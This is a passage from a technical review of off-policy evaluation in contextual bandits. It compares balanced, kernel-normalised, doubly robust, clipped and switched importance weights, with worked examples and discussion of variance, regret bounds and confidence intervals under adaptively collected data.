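The true propensities gave an almost unbiased estimate, but it was useless in practice because its error was more than twice the quantity being estimated. Balanced weights did better partly because they used more of the data. Inverse-propensity estimates use only the records whose arm matches the new policy's choice, here about 14 of the 100, whereas the balanced estimate gave positive weight to about 91. If the new policy would give an arm to one kind of person, a record of that arm from a slightly different person is still informative, provided the reward function is smooth.

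That assumption can fail, and we can't tell how often from one small problem of the author's own design. Searching for a good policy this way also takes a lot of computation, because each step of the search requires solving a new quadratic program. Kallus names this as a limitation.

*Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces* (2019) obtains weights from a classifier instead, and does not require the actions to be a short list of arms. The classifier learns to distinguish logged context-action pairs from pairs that the new policy would produce. A pair with predicted probability $q$ of coming from the new policy gets weight $q/(1-q)$. In the two-group example, the log contains 14 pairs of group B with the arm, and a policy that gives the arm to everyone would produce 200. A classifier that learns these frequencies gives $q = 200/214$, so the weight is again 14.3.

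### Dividing by a local average of the weights

A method from July 2026 keeps the inverse-propensity weights but corrects them locally. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) start from the weight $w_i=\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)$. Its average should be 1 in every context, so they divide each weight by its average among similar cases:

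$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_i}{\bar w(x_i)}\,r_i,\qquad \bar w(x)=\frac{\sum_j k_h(x,x_j)\,w_j}{\sum_j k_h(x,x_j)}.$$

The kernel $k_h$ measures similarity, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how close two people must be to count as similar. If everyone counts as similar, the result is the ordinary weighted estimate, 0.640 in the example. If only people in the same group count as similar, the estimator divides each weight by the average weight in its group. That average is 140/200 = 0.7 in group B, so each weight of 10 becomes 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3, and the estimate is 0.62.

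When the bandwidth is so small that each case is similar only to itself, every positive weight is divided by itself and becomes 1, and the estimate becomes the average reward under the *old* policy. Spear and colleagues acknowledge this bias and choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, based on how well the local averages predict the weights. They suspect that a criterion tied more closely to the final estimate would work better.

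They compared the method with ordinary weighted importance sampling on logged data made from classification datasets. When the propensities were correct, the two methods' average errors on nine datasets differed by at most 0.005, with rewards between 0 and 1. When the propensities came from a deliberately wrong model of the old policy, the kernel method had lower errors on six of seven datasets, for example 0.105 instead of 0.139 on a dataset about irregular heartbeats. Its error was higher in the one test with continuous rewards, at 0.065 against 0.057.

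The kernel method's bias towards the old policy is visible in results on a dataset of handwritten digits. For one type of learned policy, the value differed from the old policy's by 0.2 to 0.4. With wrong propensities, the kernel method's error for this type was 0.229, compared with 0.078 for the ordinary method. So the kernel method is riskiest when the new policy's performance differs most from the old one's, and that difference is often the reason for evaluating the new policy. A bandit that stores its propensities rarely has wrong ones, so it also has less to gain from the method's main advantage.

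### Why balanced weights are harder to use in a bandit

Kallus assumes that each record is an independent draw under a fixed policy. The logged arms then carry no information about the noise in the rewards, so the noise still averages zero after weighting by contexts and arms. In a bandit, however, later arms depend on earlier rewards. If an arm has few observations for some kind of person, one likely reason is that its first rewards for such people were low by chance, and balancing gives those rewards more weight.

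In the three-round example from Nie and colleagues, all cases are alike, so any weights balance the contexts, and the most stable weights are equal. The balanced estimate is therefore the plain mean, which is too low on average.

A learner that changes its policy only between batches could avoid this problem by balancing each batch separately, because within a batch the policy is fixed and the choice of arms depends only on past data and chance. But a small batch may contain no observations of a rarely tried arm in some group, which leaves nothing to reweight for that arm in that group.

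### Doubly robust Thompson sampling

Kim and colleagues built a Thompson sampling algorithm on the doubly robust idea. Their setting differs from the one used so far. Each arm $a$ has its own features $x_{t,a}$ in round $t$, such as the properties of a news article, and all $K$ arms share one coefficient vector $\theta$. After each round, the algorithm computes a *pseudo-reward* for every arm, using the same correction as the doubly robust reduction in the bake-off:

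$$\tilde r_t(a)=\left(1-\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{p_{a,t}}\right)x_{t,a}^\top\check\theta_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{p_{a,t}}\,r_t .$$

Here $\check\theta_t$ is a preliminary estimate from earlier rounds, for example by ordinary ridge regression on the chosen arms, and $p_{a,t}$ is the probability that the learner chooses arm $a$ in round $t$. An arm that the learner did not choose gets its predicted reward as its pseudo-reward. Suppose the prediction for the chosen arm was 0.5, its probability 0.25 and its reward 1. Its pseudo-reward is then (1 − 4) × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 2.5. If the arm's true mean is 0.7, its pseudo-reward averages (1 − 4) × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 = 1.3 when it is chosen and is 0.5 when it is not. The overall average is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.7, which equals the true mean even though the prediction was wrong.

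The algorithm then fits a ridge regression to the pseudo-rewards of all arms in all rounds:

$$\hat\theta_t=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}\sum_{a}x_{s,a}x_{s,a}^\top+\lambda_t I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{s\le t}\sum_{a}x_{s,a}\,\tilde r_s(a).$$

For Kim and colleagues, the benefit of a doubly robust estimator is that it includes the contexts of unchosen arms in the regression, so the contexts represented in the fit no longer depend on which ones the policy favors. The usual argument for the estimator is that it tolerates wrong propensities if the reward model is right, but they consider this unimportant in a bandit, where the propensities are known.

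How well this works in a single run depends on the reward model. In the example with 14 observations, a model with a separate mean for each group gives an estimate of 0.62. A model that predicts the overall mean of 0.692 for everyone gives 0.644, no better than the normalised weights alone. The bake-off also found the doubly robust reduction weaker than weighted regression, though in that study the reduction passed its pseudo-losses to a classifier.

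### The regret bound and its price

Under their assumptions, Kim and colleagues state that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the regret is of order

$$\phi^{-2}\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms. The number $\phi^2$ measures how diverse the contexts are. It is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $x_{t,a}x_{t,a}^\top$ over arms, and it is close to zero if the features hardly vary in some direction. For contexts of length at most 1, $\phi^{-2}$ is at least $d$. It equals $d+2$ when contexts are uniformly distributed in a ball, so the bound is then about $d\sqrt T$.

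The bound gets worse when a group is rare. If one feature is an indicator for a group that makes up 1% of cases, $\phi^2$ is at most 0.01 and $\phi^{-2}$ is at least 100, however few features there are. The bound also gets worse when each arm has its own coefficients, as in BLTS, because stacking them into one vector gives $Kd$ coefficients. The bound is then at best $Kd\sqrt T$, compared with roughly $d\sqrt{KT}$ for BLTS.

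Kim and colleagues present $d\sqrt T$ as an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt d$ over LinTS. This is true for the LinTS bound that doesn't depend on the number of arms, $K$. Agrawal and Goyal's alternative bound for LinTS, $d\sqrt{T\ln K}$, is larger than $d\sqrt T$ by a factor of only $\sqrt{\ln K}$, which is about 1.7 for 20 arms.

The gain comes from narrower random draws. The analysis of LinTS needs wide draws because the learner may have little information about an arm it has rarely chosen. With 20 arms, 20 features, 20,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the required scale is about 48 times a noise constant. The doubly robust algorithm uses a factor of about 0.29 because its uncertainty matrix includes the contexts of every arm.

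That is safe only if the pseudo-rewards of neglected arms contain evidence, and the resampling undermines this. The algorithm redraws whenever the selected arm has a probability at or below a threshold, which must be at least $1/(K+1)$, or one third with two arms. Suppose an arm wins 10% of draws. In round 1,000, with $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm makes up to 42 attempts, so it ends up with this arm only if all 42 draws select it, which has probability $10^{-42}$. The arm's pseudo-reward is formally unbiased only because of a correction with a weight of $10^{42}$ that will never occur. In practice the algorithm feeds its own prediction back into the regression as if it were data.

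This can go wrong even in a simple two-armed bandit. Suppose the arms have separate coefficients and noiseless rewards of 0.4 and 0.8, and the learner uses the paper's draw width with $\lambda_t=\sqrt t$, as in its simulations. If the learner starts with the worse arm, the better arm wins only 22% of the next draws, which is below the threshold. The better arm is then practically excluded, its pseudo-rewards stay at the predicted value of 0, and its chance of winning a draw keeps falling. The learner gets stuck this way in half of all runs. The theorem prescribes a larger penalty, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Since fixed contexts like these satisfy the theorem's assumptions, its stated guarantee looks too strong. The risk is smaller when contexts vary and the arms share one coefficient vector, because observations of one arm then give the learner information about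 the others.

### What the simulations compared

Kim and colleagues simulated this more favourable case, with 10 or 20 arms, 20 or 30 features and 20,000 rounds. Their algorithm had lower regret than both LinTS and BLTS, especially with more features, and its coefficient estimates were more stable early on. They ran each setting ten times and reported the results as graphs.

The rewards were exactly linear in the features, so there was no misspecification for BLTS to correct. The new algorithm also used a penalty of $\lambda_t=\sqrt t$, while the others used a constant 1. The true coefficient vector had a typical length of 0.58 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so a stronger penalty would by itself have steadied the early estimates. Kim and colleagues name the penalty as a possible reason for the stability, alongside the use of all contexts. Running LinTS and BLTS with the same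 penalty would have separated the two effects.

### Replacing the arms with constructed contexts

Each round of the doubly robust method adds $K$ pseudo-rewards but only one real reward, so its variance grows with the number of arms. Kim's 2025 algorithm is meant to avoid this by compressing the contexts.

1. It takes the contexts of all unchosen arms and replaces them with at most $d$ vectors at right angles to each other, scaled so that the sum of $xx^\top$ stays the same. With 30 arms and 10 features, 30 contexts become at most 11, including that of the chosen arm.
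2. In a set of early rounds, it uses vectors that cover all $d$ directions instead. This does the work of the diversity assumption.
3. It makes an artificial choice among the constructed contexts, picking the one that belongs to the real arm with a fixed probability $\gamma$. Only then does it have a reward for the artificial choice. Otherwise it redraws both the real arm and the artificial choice before acting.
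4. It computes pseudo-rewards as before, but with the artificial probabilities. The real reward therefore has a weight of $1/\gamma$, for example 2, however unlikely the real arm was.

Kim states a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for any sequence of contexts. This would match the best possible rate.

There is a problem in the third step. After the redraws, the artificial choice is almost always the real arm's context, so it is no longer random. All other pseudo-rewards are then pure predictions from the preliminary estimate $\check\theta_t$, which is a ridge regression on the chosen arms with penalty $\gamma$. Let $V_t$ be the sum of $zz^\top$ over all constructed contexts $z$, and let $x_s$ be the context of the arm chosen in round $s$. If every redraw succeeds, the printed formula reduces to

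$$\hat\theta_t=\check\theta_t+V_t^{-1}\,\frac1\gamma\sum_{s\le t}x_s\,(r_s-x_s^\top\check\theta_t)=\big(I+V_t^{-1}\big)\,\check\theta_t ,$$

because the equation that defines ridge regression makes the sum equal to $\gamma\check\theta_t$. By round 100, the factor in front differs from 1 by at most 1%. The new estimator is thus almost exactly the ordinary unweighted one. It cannot have learned about arms the learner never tried, yet $V_t$ counts their contexts as evidence and narrows the draws accordingly. The proof misses this because it bounds the error as if the artificial choice were still random. Unless a revised argument closes this gap, the bound should not count as established.

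In Kim's simulations, the algorithm nevertheless had the lowest regret in every setting, against LinTS, LinUCB, the doubly robust algorithm and two others, but not BLTS. The simulations used 20 or 30 arms with 10 or 30 features, and in half of the rounds they set the second half of the features to zero to imitate missing information. Narrow draws don't seem to explain the result. The contexts varied enough for a nearly greedy learner to do well, but LinTS did worse even though its tuning range also included narrow draws. The code may therefore compute something other than the printed formula.

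## How much variance do the weights add, and when do they do more harm than good?

The variance of an inverse-propensity estimate grows with one over the propensity, so a few people for whom the policy rarely chose an arm can cause most of the error. In the two-group example, weighting reduces the precision of 740 observations to that of about 346. This can be worth the loss of precision when the reward model is too simple, but when the model is correct, the weights mostly add noise. They can also introduce new errors when the recorded propensities are wrong or the rewards change over time.

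### The term in one over the propensity

Let $\mu(x)$ be an arm's mean reward in context $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of the noise and $p(x)$ a fixed propensity. Each round contributes $Z=\mathbf 1\{A=a\}Y/p(X)$ to the estimate. Its mean is $\bar\mu=\mathbb E[\mu(X)]$, and its mean square in a given context is

$$\mathbb E[Z^2\mid X=x]=p(x)\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)+\mu(x)^2}{p(x)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2(x)+\mu(x)^2}{p(x)}.$$

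Squaring puts $p^2$ in the denominator, but the learner picks the arm only with probability $p$, which cancels one of the two factors. Over $n$ independent rounds,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac1n\left\{\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{p(X)}\right]+\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X))+\mathbb E\!\left[\mu(X)^2\,\frac{1-p(X)}{p(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The first term comes from noise in the rewards, and the second from the random mix of people who arrive. The third appears because the estimate counts a zero for everyone who got another arm. A doubly robust estimator replaces $\mu(X)$ in the third term with the error of its reward model but leaves the first term unchanged.

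If the noise in the two-group example has a standard deviation of 0.2, the three terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.206. With 1,000 people, the standard error is √(0.347/1,000) ≈ 0.019. The noise and the zeros from group B, a fifth of the population, make up 0.242 of the 0.347.

A better estimator cannot always avoid this. In *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) proved that when contexts rarely repeat and no reliable reward model exists, every estimator has a worst-case error that scales with the squared weights in the same way. Their lower bound contains a factor of 1/700, so it shows how the error scales but gives only a loose lower limit on its size.

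### Why a good learner makes it worse

As a bandit drops poor arms to lower its regret, their propensities shrink. If an arm's propensity in group B falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the standard error rises from 0.019 to 0.052. At 0.001 it is 0.16, but that figure is misleading because most estimates fall near one of two values. In 82% of runs, none of the 200 people in group B gets the arm, and the estimate is close to 0.56. In most of the other runs, one person gets it and has a weight of 1,000, and the estimate jumps to about 0.86. The estimate is still unbiased on average over all runs, but that doesn't make the result of a single run reliable.

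Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, call this "drifting overlap". They simulated Thompson sampling with five contexts and five arms, each best in one context. They then estimated the value of giving everyone the arm that was best in the most common context. As the learner improved, it chose this arm more often in that context and less often in the other four. Those four contexts made up only 40% of arrivals, but that was enough to give the doubly robust estimate high variance and heavy tails.

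By the variance formula, if the propensity in round $t$ is about $t^{-\alpha}$, the standard error after $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$. With a constant propensity, halving the error takes four times as much data. With $\alpha=1/2$, it takes sixteen times as much. This case is realistic because a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ can try a clearly worse arm only about $\sqrt T$ times. With $\alpha=1$, the error does not shrink at all. According to *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026), the same exponent gives the best worst-case rate for learning a policy from such data, so policy learning slows down too.

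One remedy is to give noisy rounds less weight. Whitehouse and colleagues give later rounds less weight the more aggressively the bandit exploits. Zhan and colleagues multiply each round's score by $1/v_t$ or $1/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is the round's expected inverse propensity, and divide by the sum of these multipliers. In the earlier example, 1,000 similar students got exercises with probability 0.5 in the first 100 rounds and 0.02 afterwards. If we consider only noise, the ordinary inverse-propensity average is as precise as 22 equally weighted observations. The multiplier $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ raises this to 39, and $1/v_t$ raises it to 68, the full number of observations.

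When all students are alike, the $1/v_t$ factor behind the last figure equals the propensity, so it cancels the inverse-propensity weight. The bias from an unlucky start then returns, as it does with pooled propensities. The square-root version keeps part of the correction and part of the noise.

### Effective sample size and clipping

If every reward has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted mean has noise variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. This is the variance of a plain mean of

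$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

observations, the *effective sample size*. In the two-group example, 720 observations have a weight of 1/0.9 and 20 have a weight of 10. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,889, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 346.

Clipping the propensities at 0.2 halves the weight of each person in group B. A milder alternative is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) does for regression on data from a different population. The table shows both methods, with each estimate divided by the sum of its weights.

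| Weights | Weight of each person in B | Estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 10 | 0.620 | 346 |
| Clipped at 0.2 | 5 | 0.656 | 583 |
| Power of 1/2 | 3.2 | 0.669 | 676 |
| Clipped at 0.5 | 2 | 0.681 | 728 |
| None | 1 | 0.689 | 740 |

When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, clipping at 0.2 increases the total error, because it lowers the standard error of the estimate from 0.011 to 0.008 but adds a bias of 0.036. If the standard deviation were 1, the total error would be about the same with and without clipping, and with fewer than about 900 people clipping would give the smaller error. As data accumulate, the standard error shrinks but the bias stays the same, so a fixed threshold that clips any weights eventually does more harm than good. Three of the four thresholds that Dimakopoulou and colleagues tried for BLTS would leave every weight in this example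 unchanged.

The direction of the bias depends on the divisor. Dividing the clipped sum by the number of people, 1,000, gives 0.59, which is too low because clipping removes half of group B's weight without adding any elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues object to clipping, first, because it introduces bias. If a doubly robust pseudo-reward uses a threshold $\gamma$ in place of a smaller propensity $p$, its mean is $p/\gamma$ times the true mean plus $1-p/\gamma$ times the model's prediction. With $p=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the prediction gets four fifths of the weight. Second, clipping changes the weight but not which arm the learner plays, and their regret proof requires the learner to play an arm whose possible loss is small relative to the uncertainty. Both objections are correct, but their own remedy of redrawing unlikely arms can exclude an arm completely, as shown earlier.

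### Normalising, implicit exploration and switching

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small-sample bias. Spear and colleagues note that this bias vanishes as data accumulate if overlap holds and the propensities are correct, because the average weight approaches 1. According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the lower variance typically makes up for the bias. The reduction in variance depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In the two-group example, dividing lowers the standard error only from 0.019 to 0.018. But if we add 1 to every reward, the standard error rises to 0.059 without the division and stays at 0.018 with it.

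Subtracting a constant baseline $\beta$ from each reward before weighting, then adding it back afterwards, can do better. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\beta$ because the weights average 1. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats normalisation and doubly robust estimation as baseline corrections, and derives the variance-minimising constant in closed form. In the example, the best constant is about 0.32, close to group B's mean, because group B has the large weights. It reduces the standard error to 0.0124, nearly as low as the 0.0119 of a doubly robust estimator with the correct means. In practice, the constant must also be estimated from data.

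Implicit exploration adds a small constant to the denominator. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, studies bandits without contexts and works with losses between 0 and 1. The estimated loss of the chosen arm is

$$\tilde\ell_t=\frac{\ell_t}{p_t+\gamma},$$

and that of every other arm is zero. On average this multiplies the true loss by $p_t/(p_t+\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.1$, an arm with a propensity of 0.9 appears to have 90% of its true loss and an arm with a propensity of 0.1 only half. Neglected arms therefore look better than they are, and the learner goes back to them without any forced random choices. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) contrasts the two approaches: explicit exploration biases which arms the learner samples, and implicit exploration biases the loss estimates.

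The constant that Neu recommends is much smaller. For ten arms and a million rounds, it is about 0.00034, which caps the weights at roughly 2,950. With 95% probability, the regret is at most about 24,400, or 0.024 per round. But if the learner records rewards instead of losses, the bias from the same constant makes neglected arms look worse, so the learner is less likely to try them.

Wang and colleagues propose a different compromise called SWITCH. It keeps the weighted rewards where the weight is at most a threshold $\tau$ and uses a reward model's prediction $\hat r$ elsewhere. For the mean reward of a single arm $a$, the estimate is

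$$\hat\mu_{\text{switch}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}\,r_i}{p(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\Big\{\tfrac1{p(x_i)}\le\tau\Big\}+\hat r(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\Big\{\tfrac1{p(x_i)}>\tau\Big\}\right].$$

With $\tau=5$, the model replaces the data on group B, and the bias is 0.2 times the model's error for that group. A model with a single mean predicts 0.689 instead of 0.3, which shifts the estimate by 0.078, more than twice the bias from clipping. A model with a separate mean for group B avoids this bias, but it must estimate that mean from the same 20 observations, so the noise from group B hardly falls. Switching reduces the noise only if the model can use data from other people to predict outcomes for group B, which is safe only if the groups are similar in the relevant way.

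To choose $\tau$, Wang and colleagues minimise the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes the model is as wrong as the range of rewards allows. In the example it is 0.2² = 0.04, while the variance with the weights is about 0.00035, so their rule would keep the weights. They tested the method on ten classification datasets with 500 repetitions each. A version that uses the doubly robust estimator for the small weights did better overall than inverse-propensity weighting, the reward model alone, the ordinary doubly robust estimator and clipping. Its advantage was larger when they added noise to the rewards. All the tests evaluated a fixed policy on independent records, but the records a bandit produces aren't independent.

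### Controlling the variance while learning

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) builds variance control into the learner. Its algorithm searches for a good policy directly instead of fitting a reward model. After every round, it computes a clipped inverse-propensity estimate of each candidate policy's loss, adds a penalty that grows with the variance of the policy's weights, and picks the policy with the lowest total. Because of this penalty, a policy that differs a lot from what the learner has tried so far needs strong evidence to be chosen.

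The cap on the weights rises over time, in the most favourable case as $2+\ln t$, which is about 11 after 10,000 rounds. Girard and colleagues show that a cap of $c$ causes a bias of at most the average variance of the weights divided by $c-1$. In the two-group example with a cap of 5, this bound is 0.47, while the actual bias is 0.03. The bound is still useful because the variance of the weights falls as the learner's policy approaches the best one, provided that policies with nearly the lowest loss also choose nearly the same arms. Under the strongest form of this condition and with a policy class with finitely many parameters, the regret grows only like $(\ln T)^2$.

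The theorem does not assume a common minimum propensity, but Girard and colleagues say that policies used in practice keep some randomness, for example through a floor on the propensities. In a test with a deliberately unsuitable linear model, one safe arm gave a reward of 1.2 everywhere, and in the outer tenth of the context space one of four other arms gave a reward of 50. Their algorithm had far lower regret than LinUCB and LinTS. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the algorithm also replaces the linear reward model with a policy search. That search is generally a nonconvex problem, so a practical version may solve it only approximately.

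*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) replaces the usual weights with others whose variance has an upper bound no larger than that of inverse-propensity estimation, though this does not guarantee that the variance itself is lower. The result requires every policy to keep every action's probability above a fixed floor, so it does not cover a bandit that stops exploring and whose propensities approach zero.

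### When the model is already correct

If the features are fixed, the linear model is correct and the noise has constant variance, then by the Gauss–Markov theorem ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators that are linear in the rewards. Inverse-propensity weighting gives another estimator of this kind, so its variance can't be lower. If the arm in the two-group example had the same mean reward in both groups, a single number would be a correct model, and weighting would multiply the standard error of its estimate by √(740/346) ≈ 1.46, a 46% increase.

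When the model includes a slope, the weights reduce precision for the people they are supposed to help. Suppose the learner assigns exercises to 100 students with no earlier courses, 100 with one and 100 with two, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the true relation between earlier courses and scores is a straight line. Only 10 students with two earlier courses get exercises. The unweighted line also draws heavily on the other students' scores, so its prediction for this group is as precise as the mean of 28 direct observations. The weighted line relies mainly on the 10 noisy scores, so its prediction is only as precise as the mean of 14.

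*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) generalises the point to models fitted on one population and used to predict in another. It proves that if the parametric model is correct, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Weighting can be optimal when the model is misspecified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits the basic result for correct models to Shimodaira (2000) and warns that flexible models can also be misspecified.

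These results assume that the features do not depend on earlier noise. In a bandit they do, because a lucky reward changes which contexts the arm gets next. *Online Debiasing for Adaptively Collected High-dimensional Data* (2019) explains that least squares is then generally biased, so the Gauss–Markov theorem no longer applies. In *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) cite a lower bound by which the error for a single coefficient can be $\sqrt d$ times as large as with independent data, where $d$ is the number of features. For 100 features, that is a factor of ten. They show that the factor is about $\sqrt k$ if only $k$ of the features depend on past data. The lower bound applies to every estimator, including weighted ones.

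### Missing overlap, wrong records and drifting rewards

The effective sample size does not show when a deterministic learner such as LinUCB has never tried an arm on part of the population. If the learner always gives an arm to group A and never to group B, the 800 observations all have a weight of 1 and the effective sample size is 800, but the estimate is 0.7 instead of 0.62. Adding up the weights is a better check, although it cannot detect people who never arrived. With overlap and correct propensities, the weights sum on average to the number of people who arrived. Here they sum to 800, but 1,000 people arrived.

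The sum of the weights also helps to find wrongly logged propensities. If the log contains $q(x)$ and the true propensity is $p(x)$, each context counts $p(x)/q(x)$ times as much as it should, so small absolute errors matter most when the propensity is small. Recording 0.2 instead of 0.1 for group B halves the group's weight and gives the same estimate as clipping, 0.656, though here the bias is unintended. This error could occur if a business rule overrides some of the learner's choices after the program has stored the probability, or if an algorithm that redraws arms stores the probability of the first draw. The weights in group B would then sum to about 100 for 200 arrivals, more than three standard deviations below the expected total of 200. With much smaller groups or propensities, chance could hide the error.

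Weights can also make an estimate out of date. Zhan and colleagues assume that contexts and potential rewards follow the same distribution in every round. Suppose instead that an arm's mean reward rises from 0.4 in the first 500 rounds to 0.7 in the next 500, while the learner's probability of trying it rises from 0.02 to 0.9. The learner collects about 10 observations of the arm in the first half and 450 in the second. The plain mean is 0.69, close to the current value. The weighted mean is 0.55, because the 10 old observations, each with a weight of 50, carry half the total weight. If another arm yields 0.6, weighting makes the learner abandon the better arm. If the learner had instead tried the arm often at first and rarely after it improved, the weights would bring the estimate closer to the current value.

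Averaging over all rounds causes problems when rewards change, but weighted algorithms can be built to handle such changes. Neu ran a test with ten arms and a million rounds in which one arm's mean loss dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 halfway through, while the best of the others stayed at 0.4. The improved arm has the lowest total loss only after about 833,000 rounds. Over 50 runs for each setting, implicit exploration was much more robust to the change than the basic version of Exp3, and it had lower regret than a version with forced exploration. Neu also gives a variant for rewards that change repeatedly. It shares a little of each arm's score with all arms in every round, so that an arm with a poor history can recover quickly.

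## Can the collected data support confidence intervals?

The collected data can support confidence intervals if the learner stored its propensities and never stopped exploring, but an unbiased estimate is not enough. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the errors are normally distributed. In a bandit, early rewards determine later propensities, which determine how noisy the estimate is. Chance variation in early rewards can therefore shift the estimate and also change its spread, which can make the errors non-normal. The two main remedies are to collect the data with a policy whose propensities stabilize, or to add a second set of weights that evens out the noise from round to round.

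### Unbiased but not normal

In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) describe a two-stage trial of two arms, each with a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first half of the rounds, each arm has a propensity of 0.5. In the second half, the arm with the higher average so far has a propensity of 0.9 and the other has 0.1. The table describes the inverse-propensity average for arm 1 after 10,000 rounds.

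| Arm 1 after the first half | Weight in the second half | Average error | Standard deviation around that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1.1 | +0.0056 | 0.011 |
| Behind | 10 | −0.0056 | 0.024 |

The two average errors cancel, so the estimate is unbiased. But its distribution combines a narrow hump just above the true value with a wide one just below. Collecting more data doesn't change this shape, because the shifts and the spreads shrink at the same rate.

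The effect on an interval depends on how the analyst computes its width. If the analyst used the overall standard deviation of 0.019 in every run, a 95% interval would cover the truth in 99.8% of the runs where arm 1 was ahead and in 88% of those where it was behind. If the analyst instead computed the standard error from each run's own weights, the intervals would have exactly 95% coverage in large samples because the two arms are identical, although 3.0% would lie entirely above the truth and 2.0% entirely below. Other cases lack this symmetry. When Hadad and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with three equally good arms, the standardised errors of the ordinary doubly robust estimator were far from normal.

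The usual theorem for such data requires *variance convergence*. Each round's term has a variance given everything that happened earlier, and the sum of these variances, divided by its average over many runs, must approach 1. In the two-stage trial, this ratio instead approaches 0.41 when arm 1 is ahead and 1.59 when it is behind.

### A policy with two resting places

Guo and Xu constructed an example in which a misspecified model keeps the policy from converging to the same policy in every run. The context is −4 or 1 with equal probability. Rewards have Gaussian noise, with a mean of 1/2 for one arm and 1/12 for the other in both contexts, so the first arm is always better. The learner fits a line without an intercept, $\theta_a x$, which cannot represent these constant means. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB with its probabilities clipped at 0.01, so the favoured arm had a propensity of 0.99. They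 did 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, and the same number with a policy that chose arms at random.

Without an intercept, the arm with the lower slope has the higher prediction at −4, and the other arm has the higher prediction at 1. Once the uncertainty bonuses are small, LinUCB therefore assigns a different arm to each context. If it mostly chooses the better arm at −4, fitting those cases gives that arm a negative slope, so LinUCB keeps choosing it there. If it mostly chooses the better arm at 1, the slope is positive and LinUCB keeps choosing it at 1. The table shows the slopes that each state would produce with unlimited data. The last row assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a policy that stayed in one state throughout.

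| | Better arm mostly at −4 | Better arm mostly at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted slope, better arm | −0.125 | 0.413 |
| Unweighted slope, worse arm | 0.069 | −0.021 |
| Weighted slope, better arm | −0.088 | −0.088 |
| Standard error of the weighted slope after 10,000 rounds | 0.010 | 0.034 |

In the simulation, the distributions of the unweighted slope and the propensity at −4 across runs both had two peaks. Guo and Xu computed the weighted estimate afterwards and did not use it to choose arms. It was consistent because the weights cancel the policy's influence. But its distribution was clearly not normal, because the estimates were much noisier in some runs than in others. With the random policy, its distribution was close to normal.

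We can't tell from this how badly confidence intervals would fail here, because Guo and Xu standardised the estimates from all runs together and reported no coverage for this example. If each run settles early and stays in its state, a standard limit theorem for martingales implies that dividing each error by that run's own standard error makes the errors normally distributed again. Policies that keep changing are harder to handle, such as Thompson sampling when two arms are equally good and it never settles on either.

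Correct weights don't rescue the decisions in this example either. The best slope for an arm with constant reward $c$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[X\,Y(a)]}{\mathbb E[X^2]}=\frac{-1.5\,c}{8.5},$$

which is about −0.088 for the better arm and −0.015 for the worse one. At context 1, these slopes are also the predictions, so a learner with perfect weights and unlimited data would pick the worse arm. It would lose 5/12 in half of all rounds, or about 0.21 per round. LinUCB loses the same amount in either state, and so does tossing a coin. A bandit that ignored the context would soon find the better arm, and adding an intercept would make the model correct. An analyst could compute a valid and very narrow interval around −0.088, but it would be no help in choosing an arm at context 1.

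### When does a policy settle enough?

Guo and Xu call their stability condition *scaled inverse-propensity convergence*. For arm $a$ it requires

$$\frac{r_{a,t}}{p_{a,t}(X_t)}-\rho_a(X_t)\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

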